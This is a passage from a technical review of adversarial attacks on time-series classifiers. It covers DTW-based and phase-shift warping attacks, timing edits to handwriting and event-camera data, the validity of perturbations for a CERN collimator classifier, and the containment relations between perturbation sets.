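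dist_P(X, X′) = sum over (i, j) in P of d(Xᵢ, X′ⱼ)

where d is a norm of the difference. A path through the Heartbeat table has at most 809 cells, so each step is far cheaper. The full path loss is

L_DTW = α₁ · dist_P(X, X′) − α₂ · dist_diag(X, X′)

The second term, the cost along the diagonal, has a minus sign, so it penalises examples that are close to the original when compared reading by reading. This moves the search towards examples that an ℓ2 attack would miss.

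The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a random alignment path P.
2. Set X′ = X.
3. Compute L_label + L_DTW and its gradient with respect to X′.
4. Move X′ a small distance down the gradient, with a learning rate of 0.01, and repeat up to 5,000 times.
5. Return the version of X′ with the lowest path loss.

Without the label loss and with α₂ = 0, the search would just apply the warp that P describes. For the path in the pulse table, it would turn the original pulse into the delayed one.

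The attack experiments used α₁ = α₂ = 0.5. With these equal weights, the path loss can fail to keep a new reading close to the original reading that P matches it with. Suppose one reading of a single-channel series is 0, and P matches the corresponding new reading x only with an original reading of 1. The path loss for x is 0.5·|1 − x| − 0.5·|x|, which falls from 0.5 to −0.5 as x rises from 0 to 1, then stays at −0.5 for all larger x. If the label loss is lowest at x = 3, the path loss won't pull x back towards 1, even though the distance along P has reached 2. With a smaller α₂, the path loss would increase as x moved above 1.

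The theory concerns examples within a DTW distance δ, but the published algorithm, DTW-AR, doesn't use δ or any other budget. In white-box tests on five multichannel datasets, it produced the target label for every series and every target class. This is strong evidence that the search works, but it doesn't give robust accuracy at any particular δ.

### Which paths are admissible

Some random paths destroy the series. For example, a path that runs along the top edge of the pulse table and then down the right-hand side matches the first seven new readings with the first original reading, which is 0, and the last new reading with all eight originals. The new series that minimizes the total squared difference along this path is seven zeros followed by 0.5, which no longer contains the pulse.

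Belkhouja and colleagues show a similar failure for a path near the corners of the table. They draw their random paths from a "safe range" that excludes the cells near those corners. This range acts as a loose warping band, though they don't express it as a number of time steps.

They justify DTW by arguing that it keeps series of the same class close together. Their two-dimensional map of the SyntheticControl dataset supports this, because the classes separate much better under DTW than under ℓ2. Their results on other data are less encouraging. On Epilepsy, a set of motion recordings, a classifier that copied the label of the nearest training series under DTW was right only 56% of the time, while a convolutional network reached 95%. This shows that DTW distance is an imperfect guide to class, though small DTW balls may still not mix classes, since the nearest training series may lie well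 outside any reasonable perturbation budget.

### The upper bound, and a stronger claim that fails

The cost along any path is an upper bound on DTW. The proof takes one line if both use the same d and neither takes a root. DTW is the minimum of the costs over all paths, P is one of those paths, and a minimum can't exceed any of its members:

DTW(X, X′) = min over all paths Q of dist_Q(X, X′) ≤ dist_P(X, X′)

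If the distance along P is at most δ, the DTW distance is too. This holds for any network and any series. If DTW uses a warping band, the only added condition is that P lies inside the band. Taking P to be the diagonal shows that the DTW distance never exceeds the ordinary distance.

The bound can be loose. Along the path in the pulse table, the original pulse is at distance 4 from itself, although its DTW distance from itself is 0. Each path therefore reaches only part of the DTW ball. An attacker who tried every path would cover the whole ball, since each series in it can be reached through its own optimal path. But even an eight-by-eight table has 48,639 paths, so trying a random sample of them can't prove that no adversarial example exists.

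Belkhouja and colleagues go beyond the bound and claim, as a theorem, that the chosen path always ends up as the optimal path between X and the finished example, so that the distances summed along it equal the DTW distance. They measure how far apart two paths are with PathSim, which is the sum of the distances from each cell of either path to the nearest cell of the other, divided by 2T. On ECG200, a set of single heartbeats, PathSim averaged over several random paths fell to 0 during the search.

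The chosen path is not always the single optimal path between X and X′. If both series are all zeros, for example, every path has a total distance of 0, so all paths are optimal and the one a DTW program returns depends on its tie-breaking rule.

The total difference along the alignment path P can also exceed the DTW distance. Suppose X is eight zeros and the network outputs the target label once the fourth reading reaches 1. The closest adversarial example to X is 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. If P matches the new fourth reading with three of the original zeros, the differences along P add up to 3. Along the diagonal they add up to 1, which is the DTW distance, so P is not optimal.

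The published proof assumes that minimising the total cost brings every matched pair as close together as possible, and that the recursion must then select those pairs. But the label loss can keep the pairs apart, and the recursion can select other cells if their cost is equal or lower. The theorem would need a further condition, for instance that every other path has a strictly higher cost than P. The ECG200 result suggests that something like this often happens with real heartbeats.

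The upper bound still holds, since 1 is less than 3. An attacker who relies on the path cost may overestimate the distance and discard usable examples, but won't exceed the budget by mistake. Computing the exact DTW distance once, at the end of the search, removes the error and requires computing only one table.

### How varied and how fast?

To test how varied DTW-AR's adversarial examples are, Belkhouja and colleagues ran it on the same series with different random paths. They counted an example as distinct if it was further than a threshold from all the others. At a threshold of 0.1, 87% to 93% of the examples were distinct by ℓ2 distance across the five datasets, and 96% to 98% were distinct by DTW distance. At 0.01, at least 98% were distinct by either measure.

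These thresholds are very low. A Heartbeat series has 61 channels, or 24,705 readings in all, so two examples can be 0.1 apart in ℓ2 if their readings typically differ by 0.0006. The test shows that different paths rarely produce numerically identical examples, but not that the examples exploit different weaknesses. (The DTW shares exceed the ℓ2 shares, which would be impossible if both distances used the root of summed squares. The DTW figures probably come from summing norms without a root.)

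Each step of DTW-AR was orders of magnitude faster than a step that computed the optimal path with standard DTW, FastDTW (an approximation) or banded DTW. This comparison assumes that the other attack computes a new path at every step, although it could reuse a path for several steps. DTW-AR was still slower than C&W. Its running time was modest on RacketSports, whose series have 30 time steps and six channels, but much longer on Heartbeat.

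### Pure warps through phase shifts

DTW-AR changes the readings and uses the path only to measure the change. Searching over a pure warp means adjusting τ itself. If the program looks up readings by whole-number position, a slight change to τ either has no effect or makes the value jump, so there is no useful gradient.

Lee, Kwon and Jo (2025), in *TADA*, avoid the lookup by shifting the signal through its Fourier phases, which can rotate by any real amount. One rotation would shift the whole series, so they give each time step its own:

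1. Cut out a short segment centred on the time step, extending ten readings to either side.
2. Take the Fourier transform of the segment.
3. Rotate the phases to shift the segment by δ steps. For a segment of length L, this multiplies bin k by e^(2πj·kδ/L), with the opposite rotation in the mirrored bin.
4. Transform back and keep only the central value.

If δ = 3, the central value becomes the reading three steps later. Neighbouring segments overlap, and each contributes one value to the complete warped series. A shift of more than ten steps would wrap around and take a reading from the wrong end of the segment, so the segment length also limits the warp.

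The result matches an ordinary warp exactly for whole steps, but not quite for fractions of a step. For example, moving a one-step spike of height 1 by half a step produces two readings of 0.64 with a reading of −0.21 on either side, although the original was never negative. This distortion is much smaller for smooth signals.

Lee and colleagues also require the displacements to form a valid warp: time never runs backwards, the two ends stay in place, and no step moves further than a chosen maximum. This maximum plays the same role as a warping band.

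Suppose a five-step series starts with the free parameters 0.2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3. Subtracting the smallest gives 0, 0.3, 0, 0.6 and 0.1, and the running totals are 0, 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 and 1. Stretching these totals to run from position 1 to position 5 gives 1, 2.2, 2.2, 4.6 and 5, so the displacements from the original positions are 0, 0.2, −0.8, 0.6 and 0. If the maximum allowed displacement is 0.4, halving all the displacements meets that limit and keeps the positions in order.

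Lee and colleagues built TADA for data augmentation, not to test security. They warp training series in the direction that raises the network's loss, while penalizing changes in the network's internal representation of the series, and add the warped series to the training set. They then test the network on recordings from other hospitals, research groups or devices. The table gives the average F1 score, which balances missed detections against false ones. The second column gives the scores after training with adversarial changes to the series' values instead of their timing.

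| Data | Ordinary training | Changed values | TADA | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart recordings | 0.4625 | 0.4554 | 0.4625 | 0.4708 |
| Brain recordings | 0.6115 | 0.6154 | 0.6114 | 0.6214 |
| Human activity | 0.5417 | 0.5568 | 0.5323 | 0.5619 |

Warping alone did not improve results on average. Combining it with changes to the values gave the best average on all three collections, but only 0.008 to 0.020 above ordinary training. None of these tests involved an attacker, so they don't show how much a pure warp can reduce accuracy or whether TADA training protects against one. An attack could use the differentiable layer directly, with the penalty removed and the maximum displacement as the budget.

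### Attacks that change only the timing

Published attacks that optimise timing alone still appear rare. *GENADA* (2026), a framework for attacking time-series classifiers, describes finding adversarial examples in general as a search within an ε-ball around the input. Researchers continue to develop tools for fitting warps, but often for purposes other than attacks. For example, *Time Series Classification through Diffeomorphic Time Warping (DiffTW)* (2026) uses gradient descent to fit smooth warps for classification.

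Timing attacks have an older precedent in network security, where the timing of data packets can reveal which website a person is visiting. *Blind Adversarial Network Perturbations* (2020) used small, learned timing changes that followed the same kind of distribution as natural network delays. Changes with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds reduced one classifier's accuracy by 89.6%. This is closer to a constrained pointwise attack than to a warp, because the classifier receives the timings themselves as its input values.

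Tamura, Iwana and Lee (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing*, attack classifiers that read handwriting as a sequence of pen positions. Their method, AITE, scores each time step by its contribution to the correct class, deletes the highest-scoring step other than an endpoint, and inserts a new point in the gap with the lowest score. It repeats this pair of edits until the classifier predicts the wrong label or the attack reaches a maximum number of rounds. The sequence stays the same length, but every point between the two edits shifts by one step. For example, if AITE inserts a point after step 10 and deletes step 30, the 19 pen positions in between all arrive one step later.

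AITE places each inserted point halfway between its neighbours, so the attack is nearly a pure warp. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on handwritten digits and Chinese characters. The AITE and PGD examples were both generated on a convolutional network, and the transformer rows show how well they transferred.

| Characters and network | No attack | PGD | AITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, attacked network | 98.9% | 12.4% | 25.5% |
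| Digits, transformer | 98.2% | 92.0% | 68.8% |
| Chinese, attacked network | 95.0% | 53.8% | 29.2% |
| Chinese, transformer | 96.3% | 90.4% | 47.9% |

AITE's edits transferred much better than PGD's additive changes, but the two attacks have no common budget. PGD could move each coordinate by 0.1 on the digits and only 0.03 on the Chinese characters, on a scale from −1 to 1. Tamura and colleagues don't state AITE's maximum number of rounds, and a digit has only 50 time steps, so many rounds could remove much of its shape. They haven't yet asked people whether the edited characters remain legible. Some characters needed only one insertion and one deletion and look almost identical to the originals.

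The search is also greedy, so AITE may miss edits that a better method would find. Its success depends strongly on which positions it edits. When the researchers ranked time steps by the size of the loss gradient instead, accuracy on the digits fell only to 64.6%. The digits 1 and 5 were the hardest to attack. AITE tended to turn a 2 into a 4, while PGD and C&W tended to turn it into a 7, so AITE's edits seem to exploit different weaknesses from the perturbations that PGD and C&W add.

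*Time Is All It Takes* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on spiking neural networks, which process brief pulses instead of continuous values. The networks' inputs come from event cameras, which record a timestamped event whenever a pixel becomes brighter or darker. The attacker may move these events in time but can't create, delete or otherwise alter them, and a pixel can't have two events of the same type in one time bin.

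The attack's budget limits either the largest shift of any event, the total of all shifts, or the number of events moved. If one event moves from bin 3 to bin 4 and another from bin 7 to bin 9, the largest shift is 2 bins, the total shift is 3 bins, and the number of events moved is 2.

To obtain a gradient, Yu and colleagues give each event a probability of landing in each permitted bin. An event with a 70% chance of staying and a 30% chance of moving one bin later counts as 0.7 of an event in its current bin and 0.3 in the next. At every step, a projection assigns each event to a single bin within the budget. The network classifies the result, never the fractional counts, which only guide the next update.

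On a dataset of hand gestures, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time while moving fewer than 2% of the events. This result used a budget that limits only how many events move, so each one could move to any free bin in the recording. The budget on the largest shift is more like w in a pure warp, but the attack still moves each event separately, while a warp moves neighbouring readings together.

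## Which perturbations are valid for a deployed classifier?

A perturbation reveals a real weakness in a deployed classifier only if the altered series still belongs to its original class. Otherwise, the network's new label may be correct. The sensor and preprocessing must also be able to deliver the altered series to the network, or the error cannot occur in use. A series can meet one condition without meeting the other.

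### Classes that lie close together

The argument that norm limits fail to preserve the class relies heavily on WISDM, a phone-motion dataset. Belkhouja and colleagues report that some WISDM series from different classes lie within an ℓ2 distance of 2 of each other. PGD and FGSM succeeded on more than 70% of series only when ε was at least 2. Belkhouja and colleagues argue that perturbations this large can produce series that truly belong to another class.

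The paper measures the distance between classes in ℓ2 but doesn't give the norm for ε. A WISDM series has 200 steps in three channels, or 600 readings. If ε = 2 is an ℓ2 limit, spreading the perturbation evenly changes each reading by 2/√600 ≈ 0.08. If it is an ℓ∞ limit, as is usual for FGSM, every reading can change by 2 and the perturbation's ℓ2 size can reach 49. The group's other work doesn't show which norm was meant, since Belkhouja and Doppa describe the FGSM attack of Ismail Fawaz and colleagues as ℓ2-limited when it used an ℓ∞ limit.

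The objection holds for these close pairs whichever norm is used to measure ε. The ℓ∞ distance between two series is their largest pointwise difference, which never exceeds their ℓ2 distance. Two series within 2 of each other in ℓ2 are therefore also within 2 in ℓ∞, and each lies in the other's perturbation set. In ℓ2 the problem arises at an even smaller radius, because the true class changes somewhere on the straight line between the two series, within a distance of 1 from at least one of them.

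It is less clear how many series have such a neighbour. A workshop presentation on the same group's research, CySER's *Security and Robustness of Time-Series Machine Learning* (2025), gives the smallest normalised distance between each pair of WISDM's six classes. It is 0.003 for the closest pair and 0.007 to 0.015 for the other 14. The slides don't explain the normalisation. If it means dividing an ℓ2 distance by the 600 readings, the closest classes are 1.8 apart and the others 4.2 to 9, so only one pair comes within 2. If it means dividing by √600, every pair comes within 0.4. Either way, one unusual series could account for each minimum. Some close neighbours are also to be expected, because WISDM's activities include sitting and standing, during which a phone hardly moves.

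An attack may not find the series in its perturbation set that truly belong to another class, because it follows the network's gradient, which may not point towards the nearest such series. For example, a fine ripple with an ℓ2 size of 2 might leave a recording of someone walking recognisable, even if another change of the same size would turn sitting into standing.

Belkhouja and Doppa report similar overlaps on two other datasets. In ChlorineConcentration, some series from different classes are within 0.3 of each other in ℓ2. Belkhouja and Doppa compare this distance with an average FGSM perturbation of "around 0.3" at ε = 0.3. If FGSM moved each of the 166 readings by 0.3, the perturbation's ℓ2 size was 3.9, so using ℓ2 for both figures strengthens their objection. On HAPT, the dataset of activities and changes of posture, they use ℓ∞ for both figures. Several C&W perturbations were at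 least 1.5 in size, while many pairs of series from different classes differed by less than that. This comparison is cleaner, although C&W has no fixed budget and a stricter attacker could discard its largest perturbations.

### Does DTW preserve the class better?

Switching to DTW doesn't remove the wrong-class series close to the input. The DTW distance never exceeds the ℓ2 distance, so any wrong-class series in an ℓ2 ball is also in the DTW ball with the same budget. Belkhouja and colleagues prove this inclusion and present it as an advantage, because the attacker has more series to choose from. But it also means that DTW can preserve the class better than ℓ2 only at a smaller budget. To show that it does so on WISDM, they would need to show that attacks succeed at DTW distances shorter than those between classes, but they report neither set of distances.

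Their stronger evidence comes from adversarial training on DTW-AR examples. Accuracy on clean series rose from 95% to 98% on Epilepsy and from 70% to 75% on Heartbeat, and stayed at 86% on RacketSports. Every norm-based method lowered clean accuracy on at least one dataset. As with TSA-STAT, the lack of harm suggests that most warped series kept their class on these datasets. But the norm-based training used an ε below 1, so it doesn't test the WISDM argument about budgets of 2.

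The AtrialFibrillation heart recordings would have been a more demanding test because timing matters in heart rhythms. But the network classified only 40% of its clean series correctly, with three classes to choose from, and 42% after training on DTW-AR examples. These accuracies are too low to tell us much about whether the warps preserved the diagnosis.

### When timing defines the class

Doctors define first-degree heart block solely by a delay of more than 200 milliseconds from the start of the P wave (the small hump before each heartbeat's tall spike) to the start of the spike.

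Suppose a healthy recording has 100 readings per second and a delay of 170 milliseconds between the P wave and the spike. A pure warp with a budget of w = 5 can move the P wave 50 milliseconds earlier by shortening the flat stretch before it and lengthening the one after it. The delay becomes 220 milliseconds, so "heart block" is now the correct label. Even w = 2 allows a delay of 210 milliseconds, because a warp can move the P wave earlier and the spike later. If the stretches are perfectly flat, the DTW distance between the two recordings is 0, so no choice of ε excludes the change and only a tight warping band does.

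A warp can also make a regular rhythm irregular. If beats come every 80 steps and the attacker moves them alternately five steps earlier and five later, the gaps alternate between 70 and 90 steps. Irregular gaps are one sign of atrial fibrillation, although a cardiologist would still see the P waves and might diagnose a different disturbance. A warp with fixed ends can't add or remove beats, so it preserves the average heart rate. A classifier that separates fast heart rates from slow ones is therefore less exposed to this problem than one that classifies rhythm.

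Clinicians checked that almost all of the smoothed heart recordings of Han and colleagues kept their class. Belkhouja and colleagues report no such check for warped ones. Until someone does one, the best guide is how the task defines its classes:

| Type of task | Changes in timing | Changes in value |
|---|---|---|
| Gestures and handwriting | Moderate local warps usually keep the class, because people vary their speed | Small changes keep it unless they erase or add a stroke |
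| Everyday activities | Small warps keep it, but a sustained change of pace may turn walking into jogging | Small changes usually keep it, but still postures may be very close together |
| Rising and falling trends | Warps keep the order of values and so the trend | Small changes keep it, but matching only the statistics allows a reversal |
| Heart rhythm and conduction | A uniform delay keeps it, but a local warp may change the diagnosis | Fine ripples usually keep it, but a slow hump can imitate a P wave |
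| Signals identified by their frequency | A delay keeps it, but sustained stretching may not | Changes outside the defining band usually keep it |

A DTW threat model therefore suits a gesture recogniser much better than a rhythm classifier. For a rhythm classifier, the evaluator should set the warping band from the diagnostic thresholds for heart intervals and check each warped recording against those thresholds.

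### Which changes can a sensor produce?

The CySER slides list several disturbances in recordings from real wearable sensors, including poor calibration, a change of orientation, mismatched sampling and delays. A turn to the left or right affects the forward and sideways channels together, while a tilt affects the forward and vertical channels.

Suppose an accelerometer reads 1.00 forward and 0 sideways. After a turn of 10 degrees, it reads 0.98 forward and 0.17 sideways, and the total acceleration is still 1.00. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.17 would also let an attacker raise the forward reading to 1.17 and the sideways reading to 0.17, for a total of 1.18, which no rotation can produce. A threat model for a loose sensor should therefore have the attacker choose a rotation angle, which determines the changes to all the channels.

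Timing faults are also more regular than arbitrary time warps. A sampling clock that runs slow takes fewer readings of the same movement, which compresses every channel by the same factor. A late start shifts the whole recording. A warp that speeds up one gesture and slows down the next requires the person to move differently or an attacker to edit the data.

### The crystal collimator study

Fink and colleagues (April 2026) include both the sensors and the preprocessing in their threat model. The classifier helps operators at CERN's Large Hadron Collider align crystal collimators, which are bent crystals that steer stray particles away from the beam and into an absorber. A crystal does this only within a narrow range of angles. During alignment, a motor turns the crystal while one radiation monitor near it and another near the absorber record particle losses. At the right angle, losses usually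 fall near the crystal and peak sharply at the absorber.

The network labels successive windows of this two-channel recording as channeling (good alignment), partial well (a weaker effect at the wrong angle) or no channeling. A false report of channeling could make operators stop at a poor angle, and missing real channeling uses up scarce beam time on another scan. The concern is mainly the worst effect ordinary noise could have, rather than deliberate sabotage.

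Fink and colleagues limited the noise shared by both monitors to 0.10 standard deviations and the noise specific to each monitor to 0.02. They chose these budgets as a cautious upper limit on the fluctuations in normal recordings. This helps satisfy both conditions of validity, since the monitors do fluctuate by about this much.

Before each window reaches the network, the software z-normalises each channel using only that window's mean and standard deviation. It then pads the window on the left with zeros to a length of 630 steps. These steps rule out most of the inputs that a standard attack would search.

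### Why the ball contains impossible inputs

An attacker who perturbs normalised values can create an input that no raw recording could produce. For example, the readings 10, 10, 14, 14 have a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2, so they normalise to −1, −1, 1, 1. If the attacker raises the last normalised value by 0.1, the mean becomes 0.025, but normalising a raw window always gives a mean of 0.

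Fink and colleagues' proof generalises the example to any window whose channels aren't constant and any ℓ∞ budget above zero. Changing one normalised reading by less than the budget gives a channel whose mean is no longer 0. The result is inside the ℓ∞ ball, but no raw window normalises to it. The proof needs only one impossible input per ball, but almost every input in the ball is impossible, because the inputs with a mean of exactly 0 and a standard deviation of exactly 1 form a surface with no volume.

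An impossible input may still be very close to a possible one, so how much the impossibility matters depends on what the attack changes. If the attack raises every normalised reading by 0.1, normalising again cancels the change. A pattern written into the padding would never reach the classifier, because the software fills the padding with zeros. Warps can also produce impossible inputs. Stretching the high part of −1, −1, 1, 1 can give −1, 1, 1, 1, which has a mean of 0.5, whereas a normalised series has a mean of 0.

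All this assumes that the noise or attack alters the data before preprocessing. An intruder who can edit the data between preprocessing and the network can submit any of these inputs.

### Attacking through the preprocessing

To search only possible inputs, Fink and colleagues perturb the raw window X and recompute the preprocessing at every step:

X′ = X + σ(X) · (0.10·u + 0.02·v)

network input = M · (X′ − μ(X′)) / σ(X′)

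Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each channel, and u and v are the shared and separate noise, as before. The mask M is 0 on the padding and 1 elsewhere. PGD still adjusts u and v, but the gradient now passes back through the normalisation as well as the network.

The evaluation used two attack libraries, Foolbox and ART, on 296 windows. The network's clean accuracy on these windows was 0.939. The table gives robust accuracy as the attack software reported it and after each supposed adversarial example was run through the real pipeline.

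| Attack | Library | Reported | After checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full threat model and preprocessing | Foolbox | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| Full threat model and preprocessing | ART | 0.838 | 0.838 |
| Mean and standard deviation frozen | ART | 0.777 | 0.868 |
| Padding open to change | ART | 0.716 | 0.919 |
| Plain ℓ∞ limit with preprocessing | Foolbox | 0.669 | 0.669 |
| Plain ℓ∞ limit on normalised input | Foolbox | 0.095 | 0.767 |

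The naive attack in the last row appeared to change the prediction on 268 windows, but only 69 of these changes passed the check. The first figure alone would suggest that the network is nearly useless under noise.

Ignoring the preprocessing can also make the network look more robust than it is. When the attack could change the padding, it reported 84 successes, but only 24 remained valid after preprocessing. The full attack in the same library found 48. The first search had focused on changes that the pipeline removes, and checking its results afterwards couldn't recover the valid examples it had missed. An evaluator therefore has to include the preprocessing in the search.

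The shared noise matters too. With the preprocessing handled correctly, replacing the structured noise with a plain ℓ∞ limit of 0.12 lowered robust accuracy from 0.794 to 0.669. The plain limit lets the monitors' readings move in opposite directions, which changes in the beam would not cause. The check apparently covers the padding and each channel's limit but not how far the channels may differ, which would explain why all the plain attack's successes passed it. The 0.767 figure may therefore count examples that the full threat model forbids, so it isn't a second estimate of the 0.794.

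Even 0.794 is only an upper bound, and ART's higher figure shows how much the result depends on the implementation. By the paper's definition, a window also counts as robust if the network mislabels it but the attack can't change the label, so the difference between 0.939 and 0.794 is not exactly the share of correct answers lost.

### Fine-tuning on valid attacks

Fink and colleagues then continued training the network on PGD examples made during training. The budgets limit the shared noise and the noise specific to each monitor.

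| Budgets | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.01 | 0.872 | 0.919 |
| 0.10 and 0.02 | 0.794 | 0.862 |
| 0.20 and 0.04 | 0.392 | 0.578 |

The gains are 4.7, 6.8 and 18.6 percentage points. Clean accuracy rose from 0.939 to 0.943, a difference of one window, which suggests only that fine-tuning did no harm. The largest gain is at twice the noise level that Fink and colleagues consider plausible. At the plausible level, PGD could still change about one prediction in seven, and they conclude that fully autonomous alignment remains difficult.

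They don't prove robustness. Normalisation divides by a standard deviation that depends on the perturbed readings, and verification tools need special approximations to handle that step.

### Errors that persist across windows

Operators watch the class probabilities as the window slides along the scan rather than acting on a single window, so an error that disappears at the next step may not mislead them.

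Each new window drops the oldest reading from each monitor and adds a new one. A perturbation must be consistent across windows because they share readings, and a reading altered in one window is still altered in the next. After perturbing one window, an attacker can choose only how to alter the two new readings in the next. Fink and colleagues call a consistent run of misclassified windows an adversarial sequence. They call it smooth if the class probabilities change little between consecutive windows, since sudden jumps would look suspicious. A sequence is maximal if no allowed change to the new readings can extend it. Showing this requires a proof, and in practice they can only say that a particular attack failed to extend the sequence.

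A single perturbation of the recording, optimised to lower the probability of channeling across windows 190 to 205 together, changed the network's prediction from "channeling" to "partial well" throughout that range, and the probabilities changed smoothly. Neighbouring windows share almost all their readings, and the network averages its filter responses over time, so a pattern that changes the prediction for one window has a good chance of changing it for the next.

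Fink and colleagues present this as a proof of concept. They attacked one recording, chosen because it contained all three classes, and judged the result by looking at the plot. The method doesn't enforce smoothness or search for the longest possible run. It also uses the whole scan at once, whereas an attacker working in real time would have to choose each change before seeing the later readings. The experiment doesn't estimate how often ordinary noise would happen to line up this way.

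## When does robustness to one perturbation set imply robustness to another?

A network that is robust to every perturbation in a set is also robust to any subset of that set, because the subset contains no new perturbations. Containment alone does not guarantee robustness to perturbations outside the set.

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) state in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* that if one threat model's set contains another's for almost every input, the worst-case loss on the larger set is at least as high as on the smaller one. A low worst-case loss on the larger set therefore guarantees a low one on the smaller. A low loss on the smaller set gives no such guarantee, because the loss on the larger set could be slightly or enormously higher. If two sets only partly overlap, robustness to one guarantees robustness only on the series they share.

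The rule applies to true robust accuracy, not to accuracy measured with a particular attack. A well-guided attack on a subset can find more errors than a poor search of the whole set. For example, the Wasserstein attack on heart recordings succeeded more often than PGD.

### Which sets contain others?

Adding a restriction to a perturbation set produces a subset. For example, perturbations with ℓ2 norm at most ε and energy only in certain frequency bands lie inside the full ℓ2 ball of radius ε, so a classifier that is robust to the full ball is also robust to these perturbations, whichever bands are chosen.

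Robustness to perturbations within each frequency band doesn't imply robustness to the full ℓ2 ball of the same radius. Suppose a network changes its prediction when the ℓ2 norms of a perturbation's low- and high-frequency parts add up to more than 1.2. With an ℓ2 budget of 1, an attacker who uses only one band reaches a total of at most 1 and fails. An attacker who splits the energy equally between the bands gets about 0.71 from each, or 1.41 in total, and succeeds.

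The ℓ2 ball lies inside the DTW ball of the same radius, because the diagonal is one permitted alignment path, whatever the warping band:

DTW(X, X′)² ≤ Σₜ (Xₜ − X′ₜ)² = ‖X − X′‖2²

An ℓ∞ ball of radius ε on N readings lies inside the ℓ2 ball of radius √N·ε, and therefore inside the DTW ball of the same radius. A BasicMotions series has 600 readings, so robustness to changes within a DTW distance of 2.45 would imply robustness to every ℓ∞ change of up to 0.1.

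The budgets must use the same units. Belkhouja and colleagues compare a DTW distance of at most δ with a squared ℓ2 distance of at most δ, so their δ of 0.25 corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Their theorem holds if DTW sums squared differences without taking a root, but it fails if DTW sums absolute differences, which their definition also allows. For example, if an attacker raises 100 zeros to 0.1, the squared ℓ2 distance is 1. Every alignment path has at least 100 cells that each add 0.1, so the DTW distance is 10. With δ = 1, the change is inside the ℓ2 set but outside the DTW set.

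Filters also fit inside an ℓ2 ball, though its radius depends on the signal. Suppose a filter multiplies each spectral coefficient Fₖ(X) by a factor mₖ between 1 − γ and 1 + γ. Parseval's identity, which equates the energy of the readings with that of the spectrum, gives

‖X′ − X‖2² = (1/T) · Σₖ |mₖ − 1|² · |Fₖ(X)|² ≤ γ² · ‖X‖2²

The filter therefore moves the signal by at most γ times the signal's ℓ2 norm. A z-normalised series of 100 readings has an ℓ2 norm of 10, so a filter with γ = 0.1 moves it by an ℓ2 distance of at most 1. The factors of 0 to 2 in the TSEF attack correspond to γ = 1, so the bound equals the signal's norm.

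Scaling the whole series by 1 + γ reaches the filter bound exactly. Domain experts considered amplitude scaling relevant to the time series in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025), along with missing data, random noise and a linear trend that simulates a failing sensor. A trend that adds 0.001 per step reaches 0.1 after 100 steps, so an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 contains it. Uniform noise is bounded, so it also fits inside an ℓ∞ ball, but no ball of finite radius contains every possible draw of Gaussian noise.

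A Wasserstein ball of radius ζ lies inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius ζ, provided that the distance has not been rescaled. If Dₜ is the difference between the running totals of the two series after step t, the Wasserstein distance is the sum of all the |Dₜ|. The change to reading t is Dₜ − Dₜ₋₁, so its size is at most |Dₜ| + |Dₜ₋₁|, which can't exceed that sum. Adding this bound over all t shows that the sum of the absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm) is at most 2ζ.

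Wang and colleagues motivate their Wasserstein attack with two heart recordings that they describe as close in Wasserstein distance but far apart in ℓ1. By their formula, the ℓ1 distance is at most twice the Wasserstein distance, so "close" and "far" must refer to different scales. Their other example is sounder. Two curves both differ from a third by an ℓ∞ distance of 2.88, although one looks much more like the third than the other does. The ℓ∞ ball contains both kinds of change, while the Wasserstein distance distinguishes between them.

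### Two changes to one pulse

Time warps and pointwise changes have no such simple relation. Two changes to the series (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) illustrate this.

| Change | New series | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | DTW | Spectral magnitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the pulse one step | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | Unchanged |
| Add alternating ±0.1 | 0.1, −0.1, 1.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.283 | 0.283 | The fastest wave rises from 1 to 1.8 |

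Warping doesn't reduce the distance in the second row, because the original contains only the values 0 and 1 and every new reading is at least 0.1 from both.

Neither change is small under both ℓ∞ and DTW. With a budget of 0.1, the ℓ∞ ball contains the ripple but not the moved pulse, and the DTW ball contains the moved pulse but not the ripple. Two simple classifiers show that robustness fails to carry over in either direction:

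- One checks whether the third reading exceeds 0.5. No ℓ∞ change of 0.1 can alter its answer on this series, but moving the pulse by one step does.
- The other checks whether at least four readings are below −0.06. Pushing four readings that low takes a DTW distance of more than 0.12, so the classifier withstands every change in the DTW ball of radius 0.1. The ripple pushes four readings down to −0.1 and alters the answer.

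Each frequency limit also allows only one of the two changes. A filter can produce the ripple by multiplying one coefficient by 1.8, but it can't move the pulse, because that requires changing the phases. An attacker limited to phase changes can move the pulse but can't add the ripple.

For some tasks, no classifier can do well against both small ℓ∞ noise and perturbations that move features to new positions. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves this for an artificial task with one informative feature and many weak ones. A classifier that relies on the informative feature can withstand the noise, but an attacker can hide that feature by moving it among the others. Ignoring every position the feature could occupy protects against the move but forces the classifier to rely on the weak features, which an attacker can overwhelm by changing all of them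 slightly. The proof depends on how that task distributes its information, and a real series may have features that remain informative under both attacks.

### When a small warp is also a small pointwise change

The pulse is an extreme case because it rises and falls within a single step. On a smoother signal, a small warp can be a small pointwise change too. In a pure warp, the new reading at time t comes from position τ(t), at most w steps away. Let G be the largest difference between neighbouring readings, which is the signal's steepest slope per step. If the attacker interpolates linearly between readings, then

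|X′(t) − X(t)| = |X(τ(t)) − X(t)| ≤ |τ(t) − t| · G ≤ w · G

A sine wave of amplitude 1 that repeats every 50 readings has a maximum slope of about 0.126 per step. Shifting it by up to two steps changes each reading by at most about 0.251. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.252 therefore contains every warp of this wave by up to two steps.

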